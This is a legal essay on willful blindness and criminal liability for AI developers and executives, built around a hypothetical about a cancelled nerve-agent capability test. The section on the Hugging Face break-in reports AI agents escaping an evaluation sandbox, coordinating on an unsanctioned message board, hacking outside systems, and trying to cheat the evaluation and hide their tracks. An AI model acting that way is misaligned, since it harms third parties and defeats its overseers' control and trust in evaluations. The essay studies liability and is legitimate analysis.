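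The Supreme Court drew this line for sellers of ordinary goods in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). It held that people who sold sugar and yeast to bootleggers did not join the bootleggers' conspiracy merely by knowing what the goods were for. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine by mail than his patients could have needed. The Court reasoned that sugar has many innocent uses, whereas morphine is a restricted drug. A company that knowingly keeps selling it in such quantities, and encourages the buyer to order more, probably shares the buyer's purpose.

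Knowledge can therefore be evidence of purpose, although willful blindness is presumably weaker evidence. A seller who is certain that his customer is a drug dealer, and offers him a discount, seems to have joined in the drug dealing. A seller who only suspects it and avoids finding out may just prefer not to think about the customer.

Accomplice liability also depends partly on knowledge. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice to the crime of using a gun in a drug deal must know in advance that a confederate will have one. A prosecutor could use willful blindness to prove that the accomplice knew about the gun, but would still have to show that he meant to help with the deal.

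### Backpage, FedEx and Twitter

Backpage.com was a classified-advertising site that the Justice Department seized in 2018, calling it the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. Prosecutors charged seven people connected with it under several laws, including the Travel Act, which requires intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. According to the indictment, employees removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing them, coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators, and capped the number of alerts they sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

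The chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and the sales and marketing director, Dan Hyer, pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023 jurors convicted the executive vice president and the chief financial officer of conspiring to facilitate prostitution. They convicted a co-founder, Michael Lacey, of a single money laundering charge and acquitted two lower-ranking managers. Willful blindness would have been an odd way to prosecute the editing, because an employee who rewrites an ad to disguise what it offers must have understood the ad.

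The prosecution of FedEx went much worse for the government. In *Heredia*, Judge Kleinfeld had warned that the majority's rule would apparently make FedEx a felon for not opening its packages. Seven years later, in 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with distributing controlled substances and conspiring to distribute them, for shipping pills from online pharmacies that required only a questionnaire. They did not have to rely on unopened packages, because the indictment alleged that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Food and Drug Administration and Congress had all warned FedEx, and that it kept shipping for pharmacies after learning that their owners had been arrested. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

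Judge Charles Breyer tried the FedEx case without a jury. He asked to hear from two DEA agents who had dealt with the company regularly but never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the case without explanation. According to Just Security, Breyer had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution. The dropped case sets no precedent, but it shows how hard it is to prove purpose against a company that treats its criminal customers like any other customers.

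In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a civil statute that covers anyone who aids and abets terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their sites and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court assumed this was true and still ruled unanimously for the companies. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and found that offering the group the same services as everyone else did not meet that standard. Proving willful blindness would not have helped the family, because the Court had assumed that the companies knew.

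The Court left an exception for a seller of "such dangerous wares" that selling them to a terrorist group could amount to aiding a foreseeable attack, and compared this to *Direct Sales*. A prosecutor could argue that a model able to guide a novice through making a weapon is more like morphine than sugar. The developer would answer that nearly all its customers use the same model for ordinary work, as FedEx's customers use its trucks. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger against a company that sold a version without safeguards to a group it knew to be violent.

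Just Security identifies three differences between Backpage and FedEx: how specific the help was, whether it served mainly criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around them. By these measures, a company offering a general-purpose model is in FedEx's position even if it has received warnings, unless it does something like coach users to get around its safeguards. Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, took a similar view in an August 2025 speech about digital assets. He said developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent generally should not be held responsible for other people's misuse, and that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

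### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all these cases someone else committed the crime, but in July 2026 an AI company's own software did something that would have been a crime if a person had done it. OpenAI was evaluating its models internally, with reduced safeguards, when AI agents running on them escaped their closed test environment and reached the open internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and of at least one other company. Slabe (2026) writes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation and cover their tracks.

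OpenAI reported on July 21 that its agents were responsible for the attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarizes a later investigation by the nonprofit METR, which found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

In response to the incident, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs and found three intrusions that nobody had noticed. They came from test environments that were not sealed off "due to a misunderstanding". Meta made a similar disclosure in August. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had entered an Australian government system and had interacted with US government systems in unusual ways.

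These disclosures show that a company can have evidence of break-ins in its own records without anyone there knowing, since Anthropic's intrusions went undetected until it looked. That ignorance is willful blindness only if someone suspected the intrusions and avoided checking. But since July, every executive at a leading AI company has had reason to suspect that agents can escape a test environment, which makes it harder for them to claim they never considered the possibility.

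### Whether any existing offense fits

At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the Hugging Face incident, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The obstacle to such an indictment is that the agents are not employees or people.

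Slabe argues that no criminal offense squarely fits what happened. A US corporation is criminally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, but only if a human had a guilty mind. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot meet that requirement. Krook (2026), writing mainly about UK law in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. The agent cannot be guilty, and its developer and user may both have been unable to predict what it would do.

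Criminal law has a rule for people who act through someone, or something, that cannot be guilty. Under section 2(b) of Title 18, a person who "willfully causes" an act that would be a federal crime if he did it himself can be punished as if he had. Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers can therefore be guilty of the break-in. But Johnson reports that no human at OpenAI or any other leading AI company directed, asked or even suggested that its agents commit crimes. If no person wanted the break-in, prosecutors do not seem able to use section 2(b) or to prove the intentional access that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires.

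Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI attorney, disagreed. He thought only the first company whose agents broke out could say it had not known they could, and that after several incidents, a further incident would be at least "knowing".

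Kajunju is right that companies now know what their agents are capable of. But the Act requires intentional access, and a company can know that agents sometimes break out without intending, or even expecting, a breakout in a particular run. Judge Kozinski made the same point about FedEx, which knows that some packages contain drugs but not which ones. A developer that runs thousands of evaluations, a handful of which go wrong, could make the same argument. The argument would be weaker for an agent whose earlier versions had escaped from most of their tests.

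California's law avoids some of these difficulties because a person can violate it by knowingly causing access. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the Hugging Face incident violated the state's computer-access law. The group wants an injunction rather than damages, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The case is civil, but the court may have to decide what a company must know to "cause" its agents to enter a computer, and prosecutors could rely on its answer in criminal cases.

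### Inquiries, bills and state laws

State officials have so far mostly used civil powers. On August 24 Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer protection laws, after 15 states demanded records and tighter controls. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry on September 30. No criminal charges had followed by October 13, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. Grand jury investigations are secret, so a prosecutor could be interested even though no charges have been filed. Mills also reports that the president ordered the Justice Department in June to prioritize cases in which AI agents are used to access data unlawfully. The order seems aimed more at people who hack with agents than at developers whose agents hack unprompted.

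Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the September 30 hearing and used it to argue for making AI companies liable. He compared AI agents to any other product made "in a reckless kind of way". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and with the White House. Most of the other Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding".

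Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create criminal as well as civil liability. The most detailed account of its mental elements comes from a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would treat the two kinds of company differently:

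- Operators, who run an agent, would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

For developers, the relevant fact would be what the system can do, which a capability test measures. But a prosecutor would have little need for willful blindness, because "should have known" is a negligence standard and covers an executive who never suspected anything. Willful blindness could matter more for operators, whose liability depends on knowledge. These descriptions don't make clear whether an operator would have to know only that he was running an agent, or also that it was behaving recklessly. Calling an agent reckless is also odd, since recklessness normally means that someone was aware of a risk. Murphy said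 that executives could face prison if their products cause harm.

Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or commit violence, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). A committee has since approved the bill. As introduced, it would apply to a company that knew its chatbot posed such a risk or recklessly disregarded it. An executive who suspected the risk and refused to test for it could be liable for recklessness, and prosecutors would again not need to prove willful blindness.

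The two main state laws on frontier AI models, the most capable ones, carry only civil penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

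More general state crimes may still apply to what companies file under these laws. In New York, it is a misdemeanor to submit a written document to a public office for its records while knowing that it contains a false statement. An executive could face this charge, which requires knowledge, if he sent the state a safety report he strongly suspected was wrong after avoiding the test that would have settled the matter.

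## Would the doctrine reach an executive who declines to commission a capability test?

No court appears to have decided whether an AI executive who declines to test a model can be treated as knowing what the model can do. On some facts, though, the answer is fairly clear from older cases, and a hypothetical helps show which facts those are.

Suppose an AI company wants to sell its newest model to a federal agency. The agency refuses to buy any model that can guide a novice through making a particular nerve agent, and it requires a signed certificate that this one cannot. The company's previous model scored 47 out of 100 on an outside test, where 50 or more counts as having the capability. The company's forecasters estimate an 80 percent chance that the new model will reach 50. An executive reads their forecast, cancels a $400,000 outside test of the new model and signs the certificate. Six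 months later the agency commissions that test, and the same model scores 63.

### The case as it stands

Prosecutors would probably charge her with making a false statement to the government. That charge requires proof that she knew the certificate was false. The score of 63 is good evidence that it was false. If the model had scored 30, the certificate would have been true by luck, and there would be no false statement to prosecute.

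Actual knowledge would be hard to prove, because the forecast left a one-in-five chance that the certificate was true and nobody at the company had a test result that could settle the matter. Prosecutors would therefore depend on willful blindness, whereas in the cases of Charles Yi, David Geisen and Robert Hopkins they could argue that the defendant actually knew and keep willful blindness as a fallback.

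Jurors can find a high-probability belief only if they decide that the executive herself thought the model very likely had the capability. The forecast helps to prove this only if she took it seriously. The previous model's near miss also helps, since she would presumably expect a newer model to score higher. This evidence is stronger than what the U.S. Supreme Court had in *Global-Tech*, where no document showed that Pentalpha's chief executive expected to find a patent.

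Deliberate avoidance is easier to prove, because canceling a test is an action. Judge Posner thought the landlord Nicholas Janis would have been an ostrich if he had changed his route to avoid seeing his house, and the executive did something similar by stopping a test that was already on its way. Jurors would still have to find that she canceled it to avoid learning the answer, but the Fourth Circuit held in *United States v. Whittington* (1994) that prosecutors do not need direct evidence of that motive if jurors can infer it. The timing could matter, because a cancellation the day after the forecast arrived would look much worse than one a month before.

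On these facts a judge would probably give the ostrich instruction, and a jury could reasonably convict. But the case also shows why some judges dislike the doctrine. Judge Kleinfeld, who agreed with Kozinski on the result in *Heredia* but not the rule, pointed out that a witness who merely suspected there was marijuana in a car could not testify that there was, because witnesses need personal knowledge. He found it a "troubling paradox" that a person could be guilty of knowing something she did not know well enough to testify about. The paradox is sharper for the AI executive because nobody at the company knew that its model would score 63, whereas whoever loaded Heredia's trunk knew about the marijuana.

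The wording of the certificate could help the prosecutor. Kearse recorded that the monthly reports Hopkins signed included the phrase "Based on my inquiry of the person or persons who manage the system". If the executive signed something similar without asking anybody, she would actually know that statement was false. But a certification that the company had no test result showing the capability would be true.

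The table gives the likely result if one fact in the case were different.

| Change | Likely result | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is 30 percent | Not willfully blind, though perhaps reckless | *Global-Tech* |
| She sincerely believes the model lacks the capability | Not willfully blind | *Yi* (jury instruction) |
| Nobody ever planned a test | Depends on the court | *Giovannetti*, *Ramos-Atondo* |
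| The model passed a shallow test | Willfully blind if she knew it was shallow | *Jewell*, *Musselman* |
| She canceled because of cost or a release date | Willfully blind in the Ninth Circuit, less clear in the Seventh | *Heredia*, *Macias* |
| A lawyer advised her not to test | Depends on the advice | *Global-Tech* |
| The test itself was dangerous | Probably not willfully blind, unless a safer test was available | *Heredia* |
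| The company normally runs this test | Stronger case against her | *Tantchev* |
| A subordinate canceled the test | Not willfully blind, unless she arranged not to know | *Hopkins* |

### What she believed

Courts attach no number to "high probability". Neither the Supreme Court's opinion in *Global-Tech* nor the Ninth Circuit's model instruction gives one. The nearest thing to a definition is a standard from a different part of the law, "clear and convincing" evidence, which Goodwin applied when he reviewed Yi's sentence. A fact meets that standard if it is "highly probable". Lawyers place it somewhere between more likely than not and beyond a reasonable doubt.

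A forecast of 30 percent would fall well short of that. An executive who accepted it would think her certificate was probably true, and the Supreme Court has held that a "known risk" is not enough. The danger of nerve agents does not raise the probability, but it does make her look reckless, since few people would think it justifiable to take that risk to save $400,000. There is little guidance for forecasts between about 50 and 70 percent, and a judge would probably leave the question to the jury.

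However, the forecast is only evidence of what she believed. If it was 30 percent but she told a colleague that the forecasters were being timid and the model would obviously pass 50 percent, jurors could rely on her own estimate. Likewise, she might have thought the 80 percent forecast was far too high because the same team had wrongly predicted a dangerous result for four earlier models.

If jurors accept that the executive sincerely believed the model lacked the capability, they should acquit her. In the Ninth Circuit, the judge would tell them so. According to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, the Second Circuit found a jury instruction faulty in *United States v. Kaiser* (2010) partly because it did not suggest that actual belief would clear the defendant. *Global-Tech* has no express exception for actual belief, so elsewhere her lawyer might have to ask for such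 an instruction.

The belief has to be about the fact in question. An executive may sincerely think a model is safe because its safeguards will block dangerous requests, while also thinking it could easily help someone who got around them make a nerve agent. If the certificate is about what the model can do, her confidence in the safeguards is not a belief that the model lacks the capability. A lawyer could easily exploit this confusion at trial, since "safe" and "not capable" seem to mean the same thing to people outside the field.

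### General warnings about AI

Suppose the forecasters had never written anything, but the executive had given a speech warning that AI models would soon help people make chemical weapons. The speech would be weak evidence of what she believed about the model she certified. A Just Security article predicts that "mere awareness of generalized risks" will seldom make an AI developer criminally liable. Kozinski's distinction between FedEx's packages in general and any particular package applies here too.

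*People v. Knoller* (2007), which Just Security discusses, is an example of a specific warning. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs that killed a neighbor in the hallway of their apartment building. Everyone knows large dogs can be dangerous, but people had told Knoller that these two had killed livestock, and in about 30 incidents they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. She admitted she was not strong enough to control them, and still walked them without muzzles. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. That charge required awareness that she was endangering life, not knowledge as an element of a statute, so the case is useful mainly as an example of evidence that someone was warned.

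A speech could still help prosecutors. It would stop the executive from claiming that the danger had never occurred to her. It could also support an inference when combined with what she knew about the model. If she had told the audience that each new generation gains about ten points on weapons tests, and she knew that the last one had scored 47, jurors could infer that she expected the new one to score about 57. A warning that AI in general may soon be dangerous doesn't support that kind of inference.

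### No test, or a weak one

If nobody had ever planned a test, the prosecutor could not point to a cancelled one. This might not matter much in the Ninth Circuit, where a failure to investigate can be a deliberate action. In the Seventh Circuit, the executive could argue that, like Janis, she had only failed to be curious. The prosecutor could reply that Janis had no particular reason to check on his tenants, while she had an obvious reason to test the model because she signed a certificate promising a customer that it could not do something. Seventh Circuit judges also expect people in positions of responsibility to ask more questions. An executive who released the model without promising anything would be in a much stronger position.

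Now suppose she replaced the outside test with a cheap one. A contractor leaves all the model's safeguards on and asks it 20 questions about nerve agents. The model refuses to answer any of them and so passes, but the result shows very little about what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

Charles Jewell searched part of his car but was still convicted, because he did not search the most suspicious place. The executive would be in much the same position if the contractor's report warned that the questions did not measure what the model can do without safeguards, and she read that warning and signed anyway. The chiropractor Carrie Musselman lost for a related reason, because she asked people who were unlikely to answer honestly.

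A weak test can help an executive who did not know it was weak. If she trusted the contractor's claim that it was thorough, she sincerely believed that the model lacked the capability. Yi tried this defense with his supposedly negative asbestos test, but the jurors did not have to believe him. Under the two-part *Global-Tech* standard, a weak test makes it more plausible that she thought the model lacked the capability, but it is also good evidence of avoidance if she chose it because it was weak.

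Repeating a test until the model passes would be worse. At Hopkins's factory, 54 of the 78 weekly samples went to the laboratory later than Tuesday, the first day a sample was ready, and an employee testified that Hopkins had caused tampering about 40 percent of the time. An AI company could do something similar by running several rounds of a test and reporting only the lowest score. An executive who had seen the other scores would actually know about the capability, so the prosecutor would not need to prove willful blindness.

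### Why she canceled it

The executive's lawyer would probably argue that she canceled the test for an ordinary business reason. Saving money is not an excuse in the Ninth Circuit if she was free to pay for the test, but it might be one in the Seventh. Even there, she would have to persuade jurors that cost was why she canceled it. It seems unlikely that a company with a $50 million contract at stake would cancel a test to save $400,000, and it could have asked for a cheaper version.

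A release date is a slightly better reason, but it does not fully explain why she canceled the test. An executive who cared only about the date could have released the model on time, let the test continue and signed the certificate when the result came in. Canceling the test makes more sense if she did not want the result.

Legal advice could help or hurt her. Suppose a lawyer who had seen the forecast told her that she could lawfully sign without a test. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2023), writing about executives who delay reporting dangerous products, says that reasonable reliance on a lawyer may be a valuable defense to a crime that requires willful and unlawful intent. The false-statement law requires that she acted willfully, so the advice might persuade jurors that she thought she was obeying the law. It would help less with a crime that requires only knowledge of the facts. For example,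 the Second Circuit held that prosecutors did not have to prove Hopkins knew he was violating the law or his company's permit.

The advice would not help her if she had kept the forecast from the lawyer, as Pentalpha had withheld the fact that it copied SEB's fryer. If the lawyer had told her not to run the test because a bad result would look bad in court, the advice would be evidence against her. Wanting to avoid a damaging record is very close to wanting to deny knowledge later, the motive that even Kleinfeld thought sufficient. Her defense lawyer might advise her not to mention the conversation, since a defendant who relies on legal advice usually has to disclose it.

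Her best reason for declining is probably that the test itself is dangerous. Testers may have to remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and in July 2026 AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's own evaluations. An executive with a credible report that the test might leak instructions for making a nerve agent could argue that she fits the exception in *Heredia* for people who had no real choice.

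The danger of testing would explain why the AI executive did not test the model, but not why she then signed a promise to the agency that it lacked the capability. She was free not to sign, whereas Heredia was already carrying the marijuana when, she claimed, she could not safely stop her car. Jurors would also want to know whether a safer test was available, such as written questions that experts could score without making anything.

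### Company practice and delegation

If the company had run the same outside test on its last five models, canceling it for the sixth would look suspicious, as Nikolay Tantchev's unopened containers did. If the company usually skipped the test for minor updates, the cancellation would mean less, but the executive would have to explain why she considered this update minor when her own forecasters thought the model would probably cross a line no earlier model had crossed.

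Testing practices vary too much across the industry to settle what an executive's refusal to test means. Anthropic publishes results from weapons-related tests and OpenAI has set out terms for paying outside testers, but both can still choose to skip some tests. A prosecutor could use the published results to show that executives at leading companies know such tests exist and what they are for, while defense lawyers could cite the companies' discretion to argue that skipping one is normal. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues complained in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that frontier companies were often highly opaque about their testing, which would make it hard for either side to prove what other companies do.

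Common practice matters differently in criminal law than in negligence. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. In a negligence case, a court could reason the same way about a $400,000 test. A criminal case about knowledge, though, depends on what the executive was thinking, and if the whole industry neglects such tests, jurors might believe she skipped hers without giving it much thought.

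A company can also adopt a practice to avoid knowing something. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge". If the executive wrote the policy on minor updates the week after she saw the forecast, the policy would be part of the evidence against her.

In the last variation, a subordinate cancels the test. If the head of testing did it on his own and the executive never saw the forecast, she had no high-probability belief and did nothing to avoid learning the truth. She might be negligent for signing so casually. It would be different if she had read the forecast, told him to deal with the testing and added that she did not need to hear about it. One of Hopkins's employees testified that when he reported a bad sample, Hopkins answered, "See what you could do with it." Three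 hours later the employee came back with a good one, and Hopkins signed the paperwork without asking how he got it. An executive who gives vague instructions and never asks about the outcome could expect a prosecutor to compare her to Hopkins.

### A result that nobody has produced

The marijuana was in Jewell's trunk and the asbestos reports were in Yi's binder, so either man could have learned the truth by looking. An AI executive who declines to commission the test has no result to look at, so she can truthfully tell a jury that she did not ignore, hide or throw one away.

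The test might also have failed to settle whether the model had the capability, because a model can do badly when testers do not know how to get the best out of it. Suppose the test would detect the capability 70 percent of the time if the model had it, and would never detect it by mistake. Given the 80 percent forecast, the chance of a positive result was 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. A negative result would have lowered the probability that the model had the capability only to 0.24 / 0.44, or about 55 percent.

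This arithmetic helps the executive less than it might seem to. It shows that a single good result would not have justified an unqualified certificate, so she should have asked for more testing or signed a weaker statement. It also shows that the most likely outcome of the test she canceled was proof that the certificate was false.

The stronger reply to her argument is that the capability was already a fact about the model. Training had fixed the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, before anyone thought about testing it. The test would have revealed what the model could do, just as a laboratory test reveals how much asbestos is in a ceiling. *Global-Tech* requires deliberate actions to avoid learning "of that fact", and the relevant fact is what the model can do. In principle, then, it should not matter that nobody had written a test report.

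The closest precedent concerns PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The defendants in *United States v. Pacific Hide & Fur Depot, Inc* (1985), as summarized in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, had disposed of equipment that contained PCBs. They were guilty only if they knew that the concentration, which cannot be seen, was illegally high. The court accepted that jurors can sometimes infer such knowledge from a defendant's awareness of what the equipment probably contained. But it held that the trial judge should not have given a willful blindness instruction, because there was too little evidence that the defendants had avoided finding out.

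*Pacific Hide*, which Anthony Kennedy wrote while he was on the Ninth Circuit, supports the view that the doctrine can apply to a fact only a test would confirm. It also suggests that failing to order a test is not enough, which would help an executive whose company had never planned one. In the invented case, the cancellation supplies the kind of evidence that was missing in *Pacific Hide*. The decision is also a weaker precedent for defendants than it used to be. In *Heredia*, Kozinski's majority overruled the earlier decision's requirement that the defendant wanted to prepare a defense, and told appeals judges to defer to trial judges on whether the evidence justifies the instruction.

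A model's capability is harder to determine than a concentration of PCBs. It depends partly on the tools and instructions people give the model, and testers keep finding better ones. If the agency had reached the score of 63 with methods invented after the executive signed, her lawyer could argue that the certificate was true in the sense she meant. Somebody also had to choose the cutoff of 50. A prosecutor would want a certificate that named the test and the score, and a result obtained with methods available when she signed.

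Declining to check is also different from failing to invent a way to check. Heredia's lawyer argued at trial that she could not have checked the trunk even if she had wanted to, because her key did not open it. Federal agents had to break the lock with a screwdriver, and Kleinfeld asked whether she should have carried tools with her. The executive in the invented case already had a contractor ready to start. A company that suspects a danger for which nobody has designed a test is closer to Heredia's position, and a court would probably be reluctant to treat its failure to invent one as deliberate avoidance.

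### Can a formula measure avoidance?

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure how easily a company could have found something out. He starts from the philosophical theory that a notebook or a phone can be part of a person's mind, and treats a company's databases and AI systems as part of what the company knows. Each way of checking a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

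score = 1 / (1 + *c*/*r*) × (1 − *e*)

Here *c* is the time or other resources the check takes, *r* is a reference amount of those resources that depends on the context, and *e* is the chance that the check gives a wrong answer. A quick and reliable check scores close to 1. Perrier argues that a company's deliberate choice not to run such a check when one was available is evidence of willful blindness.

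In one of his examples, a bank could search its records in seconds for signs that customers are evading sanctions, but a manager tells the compliance staff not to run any new searches until the next audit. In another, a data scientist at a drug company notices a possible side effect, and her manager tells her not to go "chasing statistical ghosts" with a simple test that would confirm it.

Perrier is right that a cheap and reliable check makes a failure to look harder to explain. But in both examples the manager's order would be strong evidence of avoidance even without a score. The formula also leaves out the high-probability belief. An executive who suspects nothing gets the same score as one who is almost certain, because the score measures only how easily the company could have found out. Perrier's discussion does require awareness of a high probability, but a prosecutor would have to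 prove it in the usual way. The score also describes a company. Some courts already combine different employees' knowledge to decide what a company knew, but an executive on trial is responsible only for her own state of mind.

Perrier's formula would not count the canceled capability test as a cheap check. If the test's 30 percent chance of missing the capability counts as the error, it scores 0.35 with a reference cost of $400,000 and about 0.64 with a reference cost of $4 million. Even a free test with the same error rate would score only 0.7. Perrier wants a score close to 1 for willful blindness, so by his measure the executive's refusal would be poor evidence of it, although the cancellation is the most damaging fact in the case against her.

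In Perrier's simulations, which he calls toy models, two imaginary companies search 62 invented documents. On the question about willful blindness, the company with modern AI search scored 0.83, and the one with an old keyword search scored 0 because it could not find the relevant documents. A company could therefore lower its score by never acquiring a good test. Perrier would answer that such a company ought to have known better, but that is an argument for negligence, which would not satisfy a statute that requires knowledge.

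## What does the doctrine leave uncovered, and which other standards reach it?

Suppose the executive who canceled the nerve-agent test never signed a certificate. She released the model to the public, and a year later a customer used it to make the agent and killed 40 people. A prosecutor might persuade jurors that she thought the model very likely had the capability and avoided confirming it. Under the willful blindness doctrine, they could then find that she knew what the model could do. But no federal statute makes it a crime to release a model with that capability, and a homicide charge would depend on her state of mind about whether people would die.

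### What a model can do and what people do with it

The *Model Penal Code* limits its high-probability rule to facts that already exist. The comment that Browning reprinted in *Jewell* excludes the results of a defendant's conduct, because a result is "necessarily a matter of the future at the time of acting". To cause a death knowingly under the Code, a person must be practically certain that her conduct will cause it. One reason for the difference may be that people can check existing facts, as a courier can by opening his parcel, whereas the executive could not have learned from any test who would die the following year.

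Suppose she thought there was an 80 percent chance that the model had the capability. Suppose she also thought that, if it did, there was a 10 percent chance that a customer would try to make the nerve agent and a 25 percent chance that the attempt would kill anyone. She would then have put the chance of deaths at 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2 percent. Treating her as certain of the capability raises this only to 2.5 percent, which is far below practical certainty.

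Kenneth Simons points out in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that the doctrine could in theory apply to results such as death, but courts have not used it that way. His example is an arsonist who turns off the video feed from a house she is about to burn, to avoid learning that someone inside is likely to die. A court might get around the Code's limit in her case, because whether the house is occupied is an existing fact, and anyone who knows it is occupied can be nearly certain that a fire will kill someone. The AI executive's case is harder because a customer must also decide to kill people. Simons adds that murder law already has a concept for people like the arsonist, "extreme indifference", which requires more than ordinary recklessness but not knowledge.

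### A small chance of a very large harm

Willful blindness also takes no account of how bad the suspected fact would be. Suppose one executive thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her AI model has a capability that would lead to an attack killing 10,000 people. Another thinks there is a 90 percent chance that his company's heater has a fault that will kill one person. Both cancel the test that would detect the problem. By their own estimates, the expected number of deaths is 500 for the AI executive and 0.9 for the heater executive. Yet only the heater executive believes the danger is highly probable, so only he could count as knowing about it.

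This limit is sensible for a doctrine about knowledge, because nobody knows something she thinks is 95 percent likely to be false, however terrible it would be if true. But it makes the doctrine poorly suited to catastrophic risks, which people usually worry about long before they think them probable. The risks also add up across companies. If 20 companies each released a model with an independent 5 percent chance of causing such an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, even though none of the 20 executives would have believed that her own model was probably dangerous.

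### When nobody suspects anything

A company can also arrange its work so that the decision-maker never becomes suspicious. For example, its forecasters might report only to the legal department, while its testers run a fixed list of tests that omits chemical weapons and send the chief executive a form saying the model passed. If she then signs the release in good faith, she does not believe there is a high probability that the model is dangerous, and she has done nothing that day to avoid finding out.

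She might have designed this system herself two years earlier so that bad news would not reach her. A prosecutor would still have trouble with the two-part test, because the model did not exist then and there was no fact about its capabilities for her to suspect. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report No. 3* (2017) quotes a related complaint by the legal ethicist David Luban about the Code's formula. He objects that the formula concerns what a person thought when she committed the misdeed, whereas the blame often lies in the steps she took earlier "to ward off knowledge".

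In *Model Penal Code section 2.02(7) and willful blindness*, Marcus argues that it is more reasonable to blame people for avoiding a fact if the law required them to learn it. He suggests that this may explain the case of Spurr, the Nashville bank president, who perhaps had a duty to know how much money was in a customer's account. Drug statutes impose no such duty, and Marcus thinks punishing people for avoidance without one risks convicting the innocent. Federal law does not give AI executives a general duty to find out what their models can do.

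The willful blindness doctrine weakens what Sarch calls the "clear incentives to commit crimes in a state of obliviousness", but only for people who already have strong suspicions. The incentives remain for anyone who can keep suspicions from forming. In a 2012 tax case that Simons cites, the Fourth Circuit worried about letting "the most clever, inventive, and sophisticated wrongdoers" hide behind ignorance. But the most sophisticated wrongdoer would set up reporting lines early, so that no suspicions formed and there was no need to avoid confirming them.

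The doctrine may even treat a careful company worse than a careless one. In the certificate case, the best evidence against the executive was an 80 percent forecast, which existed only because her company employed forecasters. Prosecutors would have had much less evidence against an executive at a rival that never made such a forecast.

Several other standards would fill some of these gaps, but all of them have costs.

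| Standard | Future deaths | Small risk of a huge harm | Executive suspects nothing | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willful blindness | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Treats suspicion as knowledge |
| Recklessness | Covered | Possibly covered | Not covered | Jurors judge risks in hindsight |
| Officer liability | Depends on the statute | Covered | Covered if she could have prevented the violation | Punishes people without a guilty mind |
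| Statutory definitions of knowledge | Usually not covered | Covered by a few | Mostly not covered | Stretches the word "knowing" |
| Negligence | Covered | Possibly covered | Covered if she should have suspected | Punishes honest mistakes |
| Slabe's proposed offense | Covered | Covered | Covered, but only for the company | Company must prove it was careful |

### Recklessness

Recklessness can concern a future death, and it takes severity into account because the risk must be unjustifiable. A surgeon may reasonably perform an operation with a 5 percent chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. Hardly anybody could justify a 5 percent chance of 10,000 deaths to save the cost of a test. Jurors would probably consider what was at stake even if a defense lawyer argued that 5 percent is not "substantial".

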